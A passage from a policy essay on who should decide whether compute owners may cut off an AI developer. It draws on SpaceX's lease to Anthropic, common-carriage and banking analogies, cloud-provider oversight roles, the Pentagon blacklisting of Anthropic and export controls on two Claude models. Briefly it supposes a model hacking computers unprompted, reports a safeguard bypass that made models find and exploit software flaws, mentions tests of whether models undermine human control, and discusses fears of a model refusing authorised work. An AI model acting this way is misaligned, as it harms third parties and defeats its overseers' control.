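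Supporters of separation expect it to be easier to enforce than a ban on discrimination. A regulator can easily check whether a company sells a model. To prove discrimination, it might have to show that the supplier took longer to repair Anthropic's machines than the Grok team's. Anthropic might also prefer not to complain about a supplier it depends on.

The two authors are mainly worried about large clouds squeezing their competitors, and SpaceX isn't one of the big three. Their rules would also only partly protect against a shutdown. If SpaceX gave Anthropic notice and leased the same machines to another developer, it would be refusing a lawful customer. But if SpaceX stopped renting out machines altogether, a duty to treat customers equally wouldn't stop it, because there would be no customers left. Railways once needed a regulator's permission to close a line to a city, and Sitaraman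 treats such exit restrictions as a separate kind of rule. Protecting Claude's users from a sudden withdrawal would require an exit restriction as well.

### What a supplier can reach from below

Unlike common carriage, which starts from the customer's need, the argument from depth starts from the supplier's position. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, has made this argument about the internet, where a website depends on a "stack" of services that its readers never see. EFF's *Protect the Stack*, signed by the American Civil Liberties Union, Access Now and dozens of other groups, calls on companies low in the stack not to police content, with rare exceptions.

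One argument for equal supply is that infrastructure companies lack precise tools for policing content. Twitter can block one tweet, but Amazon's cloud can only deny service to a whole site or account. An infrastructure company also often has no contact with the person who wrote the offending text or the people who read it, so it can't warn them or hear an appeal. When a court in Argentina ordered a payment processor to block payments to Uber, the order immediately affected Uber's service there, and Uber's users had no dealings with the processor. A company that intervenes once can also expect more demands to do so. After Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, dropped an extremist site, it reported many more requests from authoritarian governments to drop human rights groups.

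Cutting off Claude's compute could harm innocent customers without stopping the guilty one. If SpaceX took back its machines because one customer used Claude for fraud, all the other customers might face slower service or tighter limits, while Anthropic might go on serving the fraudster from Amazon's data centres.

The argument is much weaker if the danger lies in the model itself. Suppose that Claude began breaking into other companies' computers without anyone asking it to. Every copy would then be suspect. An owner that shut down its machines would still take a service away from honest users, but that service would be causing the damage. EFF and its co-signatories were writing about speech, where the objectionable part is usually a small share of what a company carries.

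EFF (2022) reserves the strictest duty of neutrality for services with no meaningful alternative, such as undersea cables, and admits that it was wrong to describe Cloudflare's protection as infrastructure in this sense. A site that Cloudflare dropped was soon back online with the help of free software. EFF adds that whether a service is essential can depend on the resources of whoever loses it.

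Wealthy customers can usually replace a supplier more easily, but with compute the amount they need can matter more. A start-up that rents a hundred GPUs can probably find another hundred, while Anthropic would struggle to replace all of Colossus 1 in a week, however much it offered. So under EFF's test, the largest developers may have the best claim to neutral supply, at least while compute is scarce.

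### Electricity, leases and rockets

People on both sides of this question argue by analogy. Narechania and Sitaraman's comparison of compute with electricity works well in one respect. Customers use both for thousands of purposes, and nobody expects a power company to ask whether a factory makes toys or pistols. But a power company usually has a local monopoly, which is a large part of the reason for making it serve everyone, and it doesn't compete with its customers. SpaceX competes with other compute owners and with Anthropic, its customer. It is also closer to any harm. If Claude writes a program that breaks into a hospital's network, the computation takes place on the compute owner's chips, while the power company only supplies the electricity.

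In the posts that Willison reproduced, Musk described the deal as "leasing" Colossus 1. The deal is more like a commercial lease than a power connection, since one tenant took a whole building for a term of years at a negotiated price. But this comparison supports the owner more than it supports equal supply, because a landlord may choose among tenants and may forbid some uses, such as a nightclub. The comparison is weakest when the lease ends. A shopkeeper who loses her premises can store her stock while she looks for new ones. Anthropic can keep its copy of Claude, but nobody can use Claude until it is running on other machines.

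Musk defended himself by comparing supplying compute with launching competitors' satellites. He was right to pick a business in which SpaceX serves its rivals, and if the record is as he describes it, SpaceX can tolerate helping a competitor for money. But a launch company has finished its job once the satellite is in orbit, and it has nothing to reclaim. A compute owner supplies its customer continuously and can stop at any time, so a satellite operator has much less to fear from SpaceX after launch than Anthropic has in the middle of a lease.

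The offer Musk made with the comparison was also narrower than common carriage, because it excluded any developer that doesn't take "the right steps" for humanity. If a carrier promised to launch any satellite that was good for humanity, its customers wouldn't know who would decide which satellites qualified.

### Banks and the fair banking order

A bank account is like compute in that a business can hardly operate without it, and the bank handles payments for purposes it didn't choose. But banks see individual payments and must by law watch for money laundering, whereas SpaceX may know very little about what Claude's users do. When a bank closes a company's account, that company's customers are usually still free to pay someone else. A bank can also open another account without closing an existing one, while a chip running one developer's model isn't available to another.

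Banking is still the most useful comparison, because the US government recently demanded neutral supply there. On 7 August 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order called "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), regulators had to remove "reputational risk", roughly the danger that a customer makes the bank look bad, from their guidance and examination manuals. Legal 500's *OCC Releases Report On Large Bank “Debanking Activities”* (2026) gives the order's definition of "politicized or unlawful debanking", which is restricting services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities that the bank "disagrees with or disfavors for political reasons".

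In April 2026 two of the regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted a rule to carry this out. The rule was the first binding result of a demand for neutral banks, and it limits the government's own examiners by forbidding them to criticise or penalise a bank over reputation risk. It doesn't compel banks to take or avoid any particular business (Mondaq, *FDIC And OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use Of Reputation Risk*, 2026).

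The OCC also examined the nine largest national banks it supervises and published its conclusions on 14 October 2026. National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices* (2026) describes a review of nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of bank documents. The OCC concluded that between 2020 and September 2025 the banks had vague reputation policies that disadvantaged some customers for their views or their lawful trades. The banks restricted access for industries including Arctic oil, coal, firearms, tobacco and digital assets. Smaller businesses may have suffered most, because banks made exceptions for lucrative clients. The OCC attributed many of the restrictions to pressure from politicians, shareholders and activists, which could grow as each bank tried not to stand out from the others.

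The OCC did not find that the banks had broken the law. JPMorgan replied that the report discussed "a limited number of historical interactions", and consumer advocates see little evidence of a widespread problem, according to Bloomberg's *Nine large banks engaged in so-called debanking, says US regulator*. Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) cites experts who suspect political motives. Trump had accused two of the nine banks of rejecting his business, and both denied doing so for ideological reasons. The OCC had also issued a fair-access rule in the last weeks of Trump's first term, but the Biden administration soon put it on hold, according to Covington's *Executive Order Raises Temperature on Debanking Issues* (2025).

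Fourteen months after the order, large American banks still had no general federal duty to accept every lawful customer. But they had reasons to be careful about refusing customers, because the OCC now weighs a bank's record on debanking when it decides certain applications, and is considering further rules. Its head, Jonathan Gould, says banks need not serve everyone but should judge customers by objective, risk-based criteria.

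Gould's standard would be sensible for compute owners. The reclaim statement would fail it, because "actions that harm humanity" is at least as vague as the bank policies the OCC criticised. A ban on helping people make nerve agents would pass. The order's definition would be harder to apply to SpaceX, because it depends on the supplier's motive. If SpaceX dropped Anthropic and said it needed the machines for Grok, somebody would have to find out whether the real reason was Musk's view of Claude's politics.

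### Reckless developers and full coaches

An owner that serves everyone on equal terms will serve careless developers too. Defenders of common carriage can reply that equal terms can still be strict. In 1844 a court upheld a railway depot's power to make reasonable rules for passenger safety and to expel people who broke them. A compute owner could likewise require every large developer to undergo an outside safety review.

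A reckless developer might pass the review, and a neutral owner would then have to supply it. The public would lose the owner as a second check, though an owner that knows little about the models on its machines would be a weak check.

The requirement to be lawful is also easy to meet while governments are still writing the laws on AI. The Ohio court could rely on an existing ban on gambling, but a developer may do something dangerous that no legislature has yet considered. However, carriers could refuse even lawful customers if they were dangerous or disruptive, and that exception could cover a model that threatens lives in a way no statute mentions.

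People with other motives can also use a flexible exception. Before the Civil War, a postmaster of New York tried to keep abolitionist literature out of the mail to the South, and defenders of slavery argued that such writing was dangerous because it might cause revolts. Sitaraman also lists racial discrimination among the grounds on which American carriers once excluded people. If a compute owner may refuse a lawful developer because its model is dangerous, the owner should have to identify a specific danger and produce evidence of it.

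Scarcity makes equal treatment hard to define. If three developers each want 200 megawatts from a 300-megawatt data centre, an equal split gives them 100 each, which may be useless to a developer whose training run needs 200. If the owner raises one published price until demand fits, the richest developer gets what it wants. If the owner fills applications in order, the first developer gets 200 megawatts, the second gets 100 and the third gets none. Each method disadvantages someone, but none requires the owner to judge anybody's model, and a developer can check whether the owner followed the method it announced.

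The old rule that a coach operator could turn away passengers when the coach was full also applies here. Another developer that asked for space in Colossus 1 would get none until Anthropic left, even if it had a right to equal terms. Equal treatment would matter most when the machines became free, or when SpaceX wanted them back for Grok.

An owner that builds its own models has a reason to favour them, even if it publishes its prices. Barring companies from both building models and renting out compute would remove that reason, but it could leave developers with much less compute. If the law had made SpaceX choose between the two, SpaceX might have kept Grok and left Anthropic without Colossus 1. A duty to supply every lawful developer could also reduce the compute available, if an owner with spare machines would rather leave them idle than take on the obligation.

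SpaceX could adopt one part of common carriage without giving up either business. It could publish its harm condition, specify the harms, and apply it to Grok as well as Claude. Musk would then have to accept switching off his own model for any conduct that would lead him to take machines away from Anthropic.

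## The case for leaving the decision to public authority

A harm condition that covered Grok as well as Claude would be fairer, but Musk would still decide what counted as harm. Some people would rather have a legislature or regulator, not a supplier, decide which uses of a model are unacceptable. Compute owners would then carry out those decisions, much as an airline refuses to board a passenger when security rules require it.

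The main reason to leave the decision to public authority is that most of the people who could be harmed have no contract with anyone in the supply chain. If Claude helped someone spread a disease, the victims would include people who had never heard of Anthropic. If SpaceX shut Claude down by mistake, the customers of businesses that build on it would suffer too. SpaceX answers to its shareholders, while a government answers to all of these people, at least in principle, because they can vote it out and challenge its orders in court.

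Compute owners would still have work to do, because a government can't easily see what happens inside a data centre.

### What a compute owner could do for a regulator

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how cloud providers could help governments regulate frontier models. It starts from the problem that governments learn about these models mostly from the developers' own reports, which may not be reliable. Hardware is harder to hide, and the owner of a data centre can count its chips and refuse to let a customer use them. Few companies can supply enough chips to train a frontier model, and each typically serves several developers. A regulator could therefore monitor frontier development through a handful of firms and ignore nearly all other cloud customers. Banks already do similar work when they check who their customers are and ask about suspicious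 payments.

Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles, and each needs different information.

As a securer, the provider protects the model from theft. This depends more on guards, firewalls and up-to-date software than on knowing what the customer is doing. The usual measures would stop most opportunistic thieves but probably not a foreign state's hackers.

As a record keeper, a compute provider stores the customer's name, payment details and internet addresses, and which machines the customer rented and for how long. Providers already hold most of this information for billing. After an accident, investigators could use the records to trace who had trained or run the model.

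As a verifier, the provider checks what its customers tell the government. It can confirm who they are. From the number of chips, the traffic between them and the power they draw, it can often tell whether a customer is training a model or serving a finished one. It can also estimate how much computation the customer has used:

operations = chips × peak operations per second per chip × average utilisation × seconds

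By the paper's estimate, about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 34 per cent utilisation would need 90 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which American developers then had to report a training run. The 220,000 GPUs in Colossus 1 would reach that total in about 25 days if they were no faster than H100s. But the provider can't check which data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without reading confidential code or data.

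As an enforcer, the provider can slow a customer's work, reduce its allocation or close its account. It may act on its own checks or on information from the police. It can easily close an account, but in 2024 it could not stop one model and leave the customer's others running unless it looked at the customer's code or data. If a regulator told SpaceX to stop one dangerous version of Claude, SpaceX might have to stop everything Anthropic runs on its machines.

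Heim and colleagues want the government to set formal rules, with a way to appeal, for when a developer may use compute on a large scale. But they also leave room for private judgment by suggesting that providers add safety conditions to their own terms of service. Anyone who thinks only public bodies should decide would have to reject that suggestion.

The proposed reporting scheme is a conceptual model with many acknowledged gaps, not a finished policy. Software that recognises types of workload has reached 95 per cent accuracy in research, but on a narrow range of hardware, and even a 5 per cent error rate could send regulators too many false reports. A customer could disguise its training, though this would make the training less efficient, or split it among several providers. It could also move to a country with looser rules, so the scheme needs international agreement. If developers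 learn to build dangerous models with much less compute, monitoring data centres will reveal less. Another acknowledged risk is that reporting requirements could help a government that oversteps its powers.

They also worry that a provider with a stake in a developer, or one that is itself the developer, might collude in false reports. They suggest protecting whistleblowers and sending inspectors. SpaceX, by contrast, might be too eager to report Claude because it competes with Anthropic, so a regulator would have to check its accusations as carefully as another provider's reassurances.

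### Attempts to write these duties into law

Lawmakers had a precedent in "know-your-customer" rules, which require banks to establish who they are dealing with. By 2023, both researchers and Microsoft had discussed applying such rules to customers that rent enough compute to train a frontier model.

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, took a first step toward public oversight by requiring the owners of very large computing clusters to report them, and developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a companion rule for cloud providers. It would have required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and tell the department when one of them trained a very large model. It would also have let the government make a provider cut off an account or a whole country, but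 only where foreign customers had a record of using American clouds for cyberattacks.

The rule would have done little about a model like Claude. Anthropic is American, so SpaceX would have had nothing to report about it. Heim and colleagues point out that the rule also would not have given the government any explicit power to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might do harm later. Critics thought the identity checks would fail to stop hackers and would cost American providers business. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

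California's legislature went further in 2024 when it passed SB 1047, a bill that covered American customers too. The operator of a large computing cluster would have had to identify any customer renting enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, ask what the compute was for, and assess whether the customer planned to train such a model. The operator would also have needed the ability to promptly shut down all the resources a customer was using to train or run models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

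The shutdown duty is less drastic than it sounds, because SpaceX can already turn off its own machines. The bill's provisions on clusters required a shutdown switch but didn't specify when the operator had to use it or settle the harder question of who may order a shutdown.

### Who can order a model restricted

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the developer of a general-purpose model, rather than the owner of the compute, to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission may fine a developer that doesn't comply.

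The United States has no federal law of this kind, so officials have used laws written for other purposes. The Commerce Department has used export controls to suspend access to two of Anthropic's models. The Pentagon has used procurement law to exclude Anthropic from its contracts. The Pentagon and its contractors can't use Claude in that work, but Anthropic can still sell the model to everyone else. In both cases the government acted directly on the developer and did not use compute owners as the intermediaries that Heim and colleagues had in mind.

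Both cases also give critics of public authority their strongest evidence. A government can have as much at stake as SpaceX does, because it buys AI for its armed forces and police and may dislike a developer's politics.

### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon had used a special version through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for that work always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic couldn't enforce these limits technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model. At first the Pentagon had no problem with the limits. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance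 after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it added an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude and make it available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that legislators hadn't written existing surveillance laws with AI in mind.

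On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He told Amodei that the department had many other vendors and none of them would ever hold a veto over it.

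At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the 5 p.m. deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

That ban could have made compute owners enforce it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so a literal reading would have forced them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. All three kept supplying Anthropic, which listed large commitments to them in its September prospectus. Government lawyers later read the ban much more narrowly, telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for non-Pentagon work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. SpaceX, another defence contractor, signed its lease with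 Anthropic in May.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) explains that one law covers contracts for military information systems, while the other could extend the exclusion to civilian agencies after a further review.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation on 26 March and ruled it illegal on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government gave its reasons in a single four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Its conduct also contradicted its stated fears, since Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential only days before he called it a risk, and his department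 kept negotiating with the company afterwards. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, but said it may not impose "sweeping penalties" on a critic.

Government lawyers had given a different reason for distrust at a hearing in July, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). They argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate one as it would a piece of hardware. If they were right, that is also a reason to doubt that a government could judge well which models are too dangerous to run.

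By contrast, the federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the second law, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It acknowledged that Anthropic had raised "novel and difficult questions" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The judges weighed financial harm to one company against interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

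On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their view that the legal test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the law before them didn't require the government to show that Anthropic had a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports her view that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

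On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found the reasons later. They also warned that developers will stop adding safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a blacklisting, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November, the government opposed the request, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant a rehearing.

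The Pentagon had a respectable argument that an army shouldn't let the maker of a tool it depends on decide what the tool is for. Anthropic has much the same worry about SpaceX. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

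In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon was both the customer and part of the government that would decide which uses were acceptable, and it wanted Anthropic to lift restrictions. If only public bodies may decide, a developer has no standing to refuse a use even when it is lawful only because legislators have not yet addressed the technology. Most people who favour public authority mean a legislature acting in the open, but Anthropic was dealing with a cabinet secretary who had set a three-day deadline.

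### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, then its most capable models. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that an American company had told senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards. Someone using it could have made the models find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them.

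Anthropic thought the weakness was minor and common to other developers' models. It couldn't check its users' nationalities at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

The compute owners had no reported part in this. The letter went to the developer, which could stop two models and leave the rest running. A compute owner probably couldn't have been that selective. So when a danger is confined to one model, an order to the developer does less damage than an order to the compute owner, if the developer obeys. A compute owner would be useful mainly if the developer refused.

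The process was less impressive. The department published neither the letter nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department often sends private letters like this to chip exporters, usually about particular buyers in China. The department had never used one to keep all foreigners away from a product.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that the department had told industry in three published opinions that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act to let the department control remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have that power.

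Some observers suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. Nobody has proved this, and there is some evidence against it. Mayer Brown thinks the public record gave the department factual grounds to fear that foreign military intelligence would use the models. Another developer also limited the release of its new models that month at the government's request.

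On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. It lifted the whole order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, had used Fable 5 in its business. It sued on 23 June, and The Next Web (2026) reports that it asked a federal judge to cancel the order. The company dropped the case once access returned, so no court decided whether the order was lawful. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

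### How long the courts took

Defenders of public authority can reply that the state, unlike Musk, has to justify itself before a judge. Legion, for example, was able to sue over the loss of a product it used, even though it had no contract with the Commerce Department. If SpaceX had taken its machines back and Claude had become unavailable, Legion would have had no contract with SpaceX to sue on.

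Court review made a difference in the Pentagon dispute. Less than three weeks after Anthropic sued, Lin's March order stopped the government from enforcing the first designation and Trump's instruction to the agencies. But a government order can do most of its damage before the courts finish reviewing it.

| Government action | Ruling on temporary relief | Final outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Designation challenged in California, 27 February | Granted after 27 days | Illegal, after 181 days |
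| Designation challenged in Washington, 3 March | Refused after 36 days | Upheld after 206 days, rehearing sought |
| Export-control order, 12 June | None | Department withdrew it after 18 days |

Anthropic could afford to wait six months for a judgment, though its executives said the designation might cost it billions of dollars. A start-up with one large government contract might have gone out of business by May. The export-control order ended before any court ruled on it. Even if Anthropic had sued on the first day and won temporary relief as quickly as it did in California, the ruling would have come on 29 June, a day before the department backed down.

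The department also gave much less warning than the 90 days SpaceX must give once the non-cancellable periods end. Anthropic announced the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the day of the letter. A government dealing with a real emergency could hardly wait 90 days, but an official who is mistaken or has a grudge can act just as quickly.

Lin's ruling suggests a partial remedy. She held that Anthropic was entitled to a hearing before the designation, because the government hadn't shown any urgency that would excuse skipping it. A government could always claim urgency, as it probably would have in June, and outsiders can't test the claim if the reasons are secret. Officials could still be allowed to act at once, but they would have to show a judge their evidence within a few days, in private if necessary, and the order would lapse if the judge wasn't persuaded.

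## The case for conditions judged by an independent body

Companies don't need a new law to appoint a judge who must see the evidence within days. SpaceX and Anthropic could agree in their lease to let someone outside both companies decide whether Anthropic has broken a harm condition, and to accept the decision. SpaceX would still set the condition, as other owners do, but would no longer rule on whether Anthropic had broken it. Microsoft and OpenAI made a similar arrangement in 2025, when they agreed to have an expert panel verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence.

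### What the losing side needs

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2006) ask when people have reason to go along with an unelected body, such as the World Trade Organization, whose decisions they dislike. They answer that the body must avoid serious injustice, do more good than the realistic alternatives, and keep to its own stated goals and procedures. It must also explain its decisions and let critics challenge them, because outsiders need information to check whether it meets these conditions. SpaceX has never announced a procedure for judging Claude, so it could hardly meet the condition of keeping to its stated procedures.

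In *Republicanism*, Philip Pettit (1997) is more concerned with power that nobody has used yet. On his account, one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests and opinions. A slave with a kindly master is still unfree, because his treatment depends on the master staying kind. Musk's July promise not to hurt Anthropic badly was kind, but it left Anthropic just as dependent on him. Anthropic would be less dependent if it could contest his decision before someone he doesn't control.

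Pettit was writing about people, and it is hard to sympathize with a company as large as Anthropic. But a clinic that uses Claude to manage its appointments also depends on Musk's decision, and has even less say in it than Anthropic does.

Six requirements follow from these two accounts. SpaceX has to publish its rules in advance, because Anthropic can't comply with rules it hasn't seen. Anthropic has to see the evidence against it and be able to answer it at a hearing. The decider should gain nothing from the result, which rules out SpaceX, since a ruling against Anthropic could return hardware that SpaceX could use for Grok. The remedy should be proportionate to the breach. If SpaceX could shut down all of Colossus 1 over one bad user account, careful rules about what counts as a breach would protect Anthropic very little. Finally, the loser needs an appeal, because even an honest decider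 makes mistakes.

### Factories, loans and apartheid

The Bangladesh Accord on factory safety met most of these requirements. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and two global union federations signed a contract to inspect the factories that supplied the brands. Over 200 companies eventually joined.

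A committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives, and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, ran the scheme. It appointed a chief safety inspector who could not work for any brand, union or factory, but could not interfere with his work unless he proved dishonest or incompetent. The brands paid according to how much they bought in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. The scheme published its inspection reports. If a factory refused repairs, the brands it supplied had to warn it and, if the warnings failed, stop buying from it. When the unions thought a brand had broken its own promises, they could take the dispute to the committee and then to binding arbitration, which courts could enforce.

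The inspectors covered about 1,600 factories, and by 2019 the owners had fixed roughly 90 per cent of the hazards found in the first inspections. Brands cut off more than 100 factories that wouldn't comply. The unions started two arbitrations in 2016, and both were settled more than a year later, one for $2.3 million. So binding arbitration worked mainly as a threat and was much too slow for an emergency.

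Lenders chose a weaker design when ten banks launched the Equator Principles in 2003 to limit the environmental and social damage from large projects such as dams and mines. The borrower assesses the risks, and an independent consultant reviews the assessment for the most dangerous projects. The borrower's promises then go into the loan contract. If the borrower breaks them, the bank first works with it to fix the problem and, if that fails, may treat the loan as in default. More than 100 institutions have adopted the Principles. A compute owner could copy this sequence of steps.

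But nobody outside a bank decides whether it has followed the Principles, and the text expressly gives no rights to anyone, including people who live near a project. Banks that had signed up helped finance the Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States over the objections of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe. The banks revised the Principles in 2019, partly because of the criticism. In 2024 four of the largest American banks left the association, and no arbitrator could have stopped them because they had made no promise to anyone who could take them to arbitration.

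The Sullivan Principles show what can go wrong even with outside grading. In 1977 Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia and a director of General Motors, persuaded 12 American companies in South Africa to end segregation in their workplaces, pay black and white employees equally for equal work, and train black employees for better jobs. Many more signed later. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little graded the companies every year, largely from questionnaires that they filled in themselves, and some universities and pension funds used the grades to decide which shares to keep.

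Working conditions at these companies improved, but a company could earn the top grade while paying taxes to a government that denied most of its citizens the vote. In 1985 Sullivan gave that government two years to end apartheid. When it hadn't, he abandoned the Sullivan Principles in June 1987 and called on American companies to leave the country. The grades had measured how companies treated their staff, but Sullivan had come to think that their presence in the country was itself the harm. An auditor could make the same mistake with Anthropic by giving it full marks for punctual safety reports while Claude did a kind of damage that no report covered. Whoever writes a harm condition should therefore plan to revise the list of harms.

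### Who checks AI developers now

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Newsom signed two laws on private AI auditors. Under the first (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria. A developer may pay its auditor at market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result.

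No developer has to hire one of these auditors. If a victim of an AI system sues, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. An early draft would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. The drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators later removed this presumption. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes what remains as a voluntary framework.

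The second law regulates auditors. From 2029, only a registered auditor may check whether a developer has the internal controls that state law requires, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't check their own work, or assign anyone to an audit who worked on the same subject for the developer in the previous 12 months. They give their report to the developer and must list any gaps in what they could see. Neither law requires the developer to show them anything. Before removing an auditor from the register, the state must give it written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem, whereas the reclaim statement gives Anthropic no chance to fix or contest a problem.

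A dispute over SpaceX's lease probably falls outside both laws, because a landlord's conditions aren't state law. The two companies could still choose an auditor from California's register and adopt the state's independence rules. They would need to add a rule against ties to SpaceX, since California's rules mostly address ties to the company under audit. But the register doesn't open until 2029, when the leases will be in their last months.

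In September Amodei promised outside evaluators the kind of access an Anthropic employee has, and in October the company started by bringing six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, into its offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic chose METR and provides the team's computers and office space.

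The METR team can use internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that the team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit with more limited access, needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything.

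An earlier METR project shows how much redactions can matter. On 5 November, METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot", and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions by saying that the details could help others go faster.

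The redactions covered some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own Responsible Scaling Policy (quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic said it would publish its own account of where it stands, but if it disagrees with Cotra, nobody has the power to settle the matter.

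OpenAI announced a similar programme on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors can see some of what OpenAI's researchers see, including source code and training data, depending on the task, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether its models try to undermine human control. Apollo Research may explain publicly what it wasn't allowed to do.

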